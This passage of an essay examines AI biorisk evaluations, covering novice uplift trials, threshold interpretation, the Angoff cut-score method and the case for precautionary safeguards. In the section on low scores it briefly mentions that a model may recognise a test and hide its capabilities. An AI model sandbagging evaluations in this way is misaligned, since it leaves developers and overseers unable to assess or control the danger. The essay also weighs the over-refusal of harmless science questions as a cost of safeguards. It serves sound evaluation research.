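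That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 and 21% of all 56 people. The 41% probably overstates how well the others would have done with better advice, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, 27 of the 56 had plans that would have failed regardless of their manual skill.

This supports the claim that a lack of knowledge limits novices, but it counts against the claim that they could get that knowledge from the models of 2025. It also suggests that a good score on one kind of laboratory question doesn't guarantee good advice on another. Righetti noted in a 2024 post that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 39.4% on Cloning Scenarios, a test of planning how to copy and combine DNA, while experts scored 60%. This was the only one of the three laboratory tests OpenAI reported for o1-preview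 on which the model clearly did worse than experts. The models in the trial were newer, but participants had trouble with similar work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and we don't yet know whether novices would follow better advice successfully.

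Reflection AI ran a newer but much smaller trial for the release of its model Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistically significant results. Comparing the two models can show whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk, but not how much either model helps a novice, because nobody in the trial worked without a model.

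### How much help is meaningful?

Even if a model helps novices, the fourth claim also requires the help to be meaningful, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for this. A ratio can be misleading because its importance depends on how many people would succeed without the model. If 6.6% of novices complete the core tasks unaided, multiplying that by 1.4 gives about 9%, or fewer than three extra successes per hundred people. The same ratio would add 20 successes per hundred if half succeeded unaided.

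Ho and Berg found a related problem with Anthropic's threshold of a fivefold improvement for Claude Opus 4. The group with only the internet scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the scale. Measuring the difference in percentage points would avoid this problem. The METR post does this in an example, saying that a gain of 15 points would now be easier to interpret because we know roughly how many novices succeed without AI.

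AI help also counts only if people do better with it than without it. In a discussion of the post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, someone asks what to conclude if people succeed at high rates both with and without AI. The reply is that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on models would probably not reduce the risk. The trial's comparison group, which had internet access but no AI, is close to the 2021 standard in OpenAI's definition of High capability.

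How much a model helps probably depends on who uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign of this in the cell-growing task, although they could have missed a moderate difference. The post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices when assessing existential risk, and that it arrives earlier. If that is right, a model could become dangerous in the hands of experts before it helps novices enough to count as High capability.

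### What a low score shows

Righetti counts a score below the threshold as evidence of safety only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails it. He applies these conditions to the three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI used as evidence that o1-preview could not replace hands-on laboratory skills.

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
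|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Yes | No: 81%, against about 79% for experts using Google |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Plausibly, but no sample questions | Unclear: about 69%, with no expert score |
| Cloning Scenarios | No | It trailed the experts: 39% against 60% |

None of the tests met both conditions. The model matched the experts on the easiest test and trailed them only on one that may be harder than the work an attacker would do. That test is about assembling DNA, which some weapons do not involve, and each question takes professional biologists 10 to 60 minutes with special software. Righetti also suspected that the model's score on the tacit-knowledge test was already close to expert level. He was right. OpenAI later put the median expert's score at 57%.

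Righetti's post argues that he could not tell from these tests whether o1-preview was dangerous, and that perhaps OpenAI could not either. He also credits the company with publishing enough to make such criticism possible. He has since helped produce the kind of evidence he found missing, as one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial.

A low score can also come from weak elicitation or refusals. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* adds that a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, which testers cannot yet reliably rule out.

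Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models could help a novice build a weapon, and that 95 of these pass the threshold, along with 540 of the 900 harmless models.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 95 | 540 | 95 ÷ 635 = 15% |
| Below the threshold | 5 | 360 | 5 ÷ 365 = 1.4% |

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. A pass raises that chance only to 15%, while a fail lowers it to 1.4%, so a low score is much more informative than a high one. But suppose that, because of poor testing, only 70 of the 100 dangerous models show enough ability to pass, while the harmless models' results stay the same. A model that fails then has a 7.7% chance (30 ÷ 390) of being dangerous, so a low score provides very little reassurance compared with the original 10%.

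Even a well-tested model might achieve more with a person's help. Righetti cites OpenAI's results on long questions about biological threats, on which novices scored 20 to 30% with the internet and 50 to 70% with GPT-4o. In a later report, GPT-4o alone scored about zero. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, so the results may not be comparable. If they are, a test of GPT-4o alone would have missed most of the help it could give.

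### Ranking models against people, or setting a standard

Passing an 80th-percentile threshold shows where a model ranks among a group of experts, but not whether someone at that rank could get a novice through the work. The threshold is a relative standard, unlike the criterion used in a driving test, where examiners decide what a safe driver must be able to do and pass everyone who can do it, regardless of how they rank among other learners.

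A model could easily pass the threshold without being good enough to help a novice, or fail it and still be good enough. If OpenAI had recruited 12 better scientists, the threshold would have been higher than 36.4%, but a novice would have needed the same help. An adviser as good as the median expert might be enough, or even one as good as the best expert might not be. We can't tell which from the experts' scores alone.

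One of the best-known methods for setting a criterion in educational testing is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. It is common in professional licensing exams. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of someone who is only just capable of the job. The judges then estimate the probability that such a person would answer each question correctly. The average of these estimates is the cut score, the lowest passing score.

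For a dangerous-knowledge test, the judges could imagine an adviser who is barely good enough to get a novice through the laboratory work. Here are invented estimates from three judges for a five-question test.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
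| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Expected score | 56% | 46% | 48% | 50% |

The barely adequate adviser would answer an average of 2.5 of the five questions correctly, so the cut score is 50%. A model that scored 40% would fall short of it, even if it outscored four in five of the scientists who took the test. With other estimates, the cut score could be 20%, and a model could exceed it while scoring lower than most of the scientists.

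Judges usually discuss and revise their estimates, often after seeing how real people did. A developer can usefully report how much the judges disagreed, for example that their individual cut scores ranged from 46% to 56%. OpenAI also surveys experts about thresholds for Critical capability, which requires them to judge what a model must be able to do. The Angoff method would divide that judgment into many smaller ones, each about a particular question, which other experts could check.

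The hardest part of applying it here is imagining the adviser. Someone who sets a nursing exam has probably worked with barely competent nurses, but no judge has watched novices try to build a weapon with advisers of different quality, so the estimates would be partly guesswork. Judges in ordinary exams also tend to overestimate how well people do on hard questions, and SecureBio similarly expected individual virologists to do better on its test than they did. If the judges overestimated the adviser, the cut score would be too high, and a dangerous model could score below it.

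A more direct approach would be to compare test scores with the results of laboratory trials. SecureBio calls scores that predict real help "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. If novices started to succeed once models scored above 60% on a certain test, 60% would be an evidence-based threshold. One trial in which people switched freely between several models is not enough to find such a score, but records of which advice failed could help SecureBio write tests that predict success better.

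### The case for a cautious early warning

Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they wrote that Anthropic was largely justified in giving Claude Opus 4 stronger protections, because the results made the danger plausible and did not rule it out.

The main argument for this position is that one kind of mistake costs far more than the other. If a developer adds safeguards to a harmless model, it wastes money and annoys some users. If it releases a dangerous model without them, many people could die. Suppose that safeguards cost $100 million and would halve the chance that a model contributes to a disaster costing $200 billion. They pay for themselves if that chance is above 0.1%:

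$100 million ÷ (0.5 × $200 billion) = 0.001

These figures are invented, and the calculation assigns no value to the deaths. But it shows that guarding against a disaster can be worthwhile even when a developer thinks it is unlikely.

Time is another reason to act early. The METR post reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that developers released four new leading models while it ran. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to prove the danger may have no safeguards ready when the result arrives. A developer that starts early can use customers' feedback to make its models refuse fewer harmless scientific questions.

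The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check new models in between. This works for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a later trial gives a worrying result. The developer can't do this for an open model that people have already downloaded, so the same test score justifies more caution before releasing one.

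Critics object that a weak test remains weak however serious the danger is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues against relying on or mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour. It recommends working out more precisely how AI could lead to physical harm, and then running realistic tests with proper controls. Appealing to the severity of the danger can also make the test result irrelevant, because if the imagined disaster is large enough, almost any probability seems to justify almost any restriction.

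The critics are right that passing a threshold is weak evidence of how large the danger is. In the invented example of 1,000 models, a pass raised the probability of danger only from 10% to 15%. But 10% was already high enough to justify safeguards if the disaster would be bad enough. Only a low score could have been a good reason to go without them, so a pass leaves the case for safeguards in place. Most objections to the tests don't defeat this argument, because it doesn't treat a pass as proof of danger.

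Passing the threshold does not justify every precaution. Refusing to answer a harmless question slows a scientist's work, and blocking a whole field could delay research on vaccines and treatments. When the evidence is weak, safeguards that mainly affect a small set of dangerous requests are therefore easier to defend than broad restrictions.

A precautionary decision should also be reversible. Every leading OpenAI model now passes the threshold on TroubleshootingBench, so another pass wouldn't show whether the company's caution is still necessary. OpenAI could state in advance which trial result would lead it to relax its safeguards. For example, if a larger trial with 2026 models ruled out any gain above a few percentage points, the case for treating those models as High would be much weaker. If novices with models succeeded far more often than novices without them, the company would have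 the evidence of meaningful help that it said it lacked when it released GPT-5.
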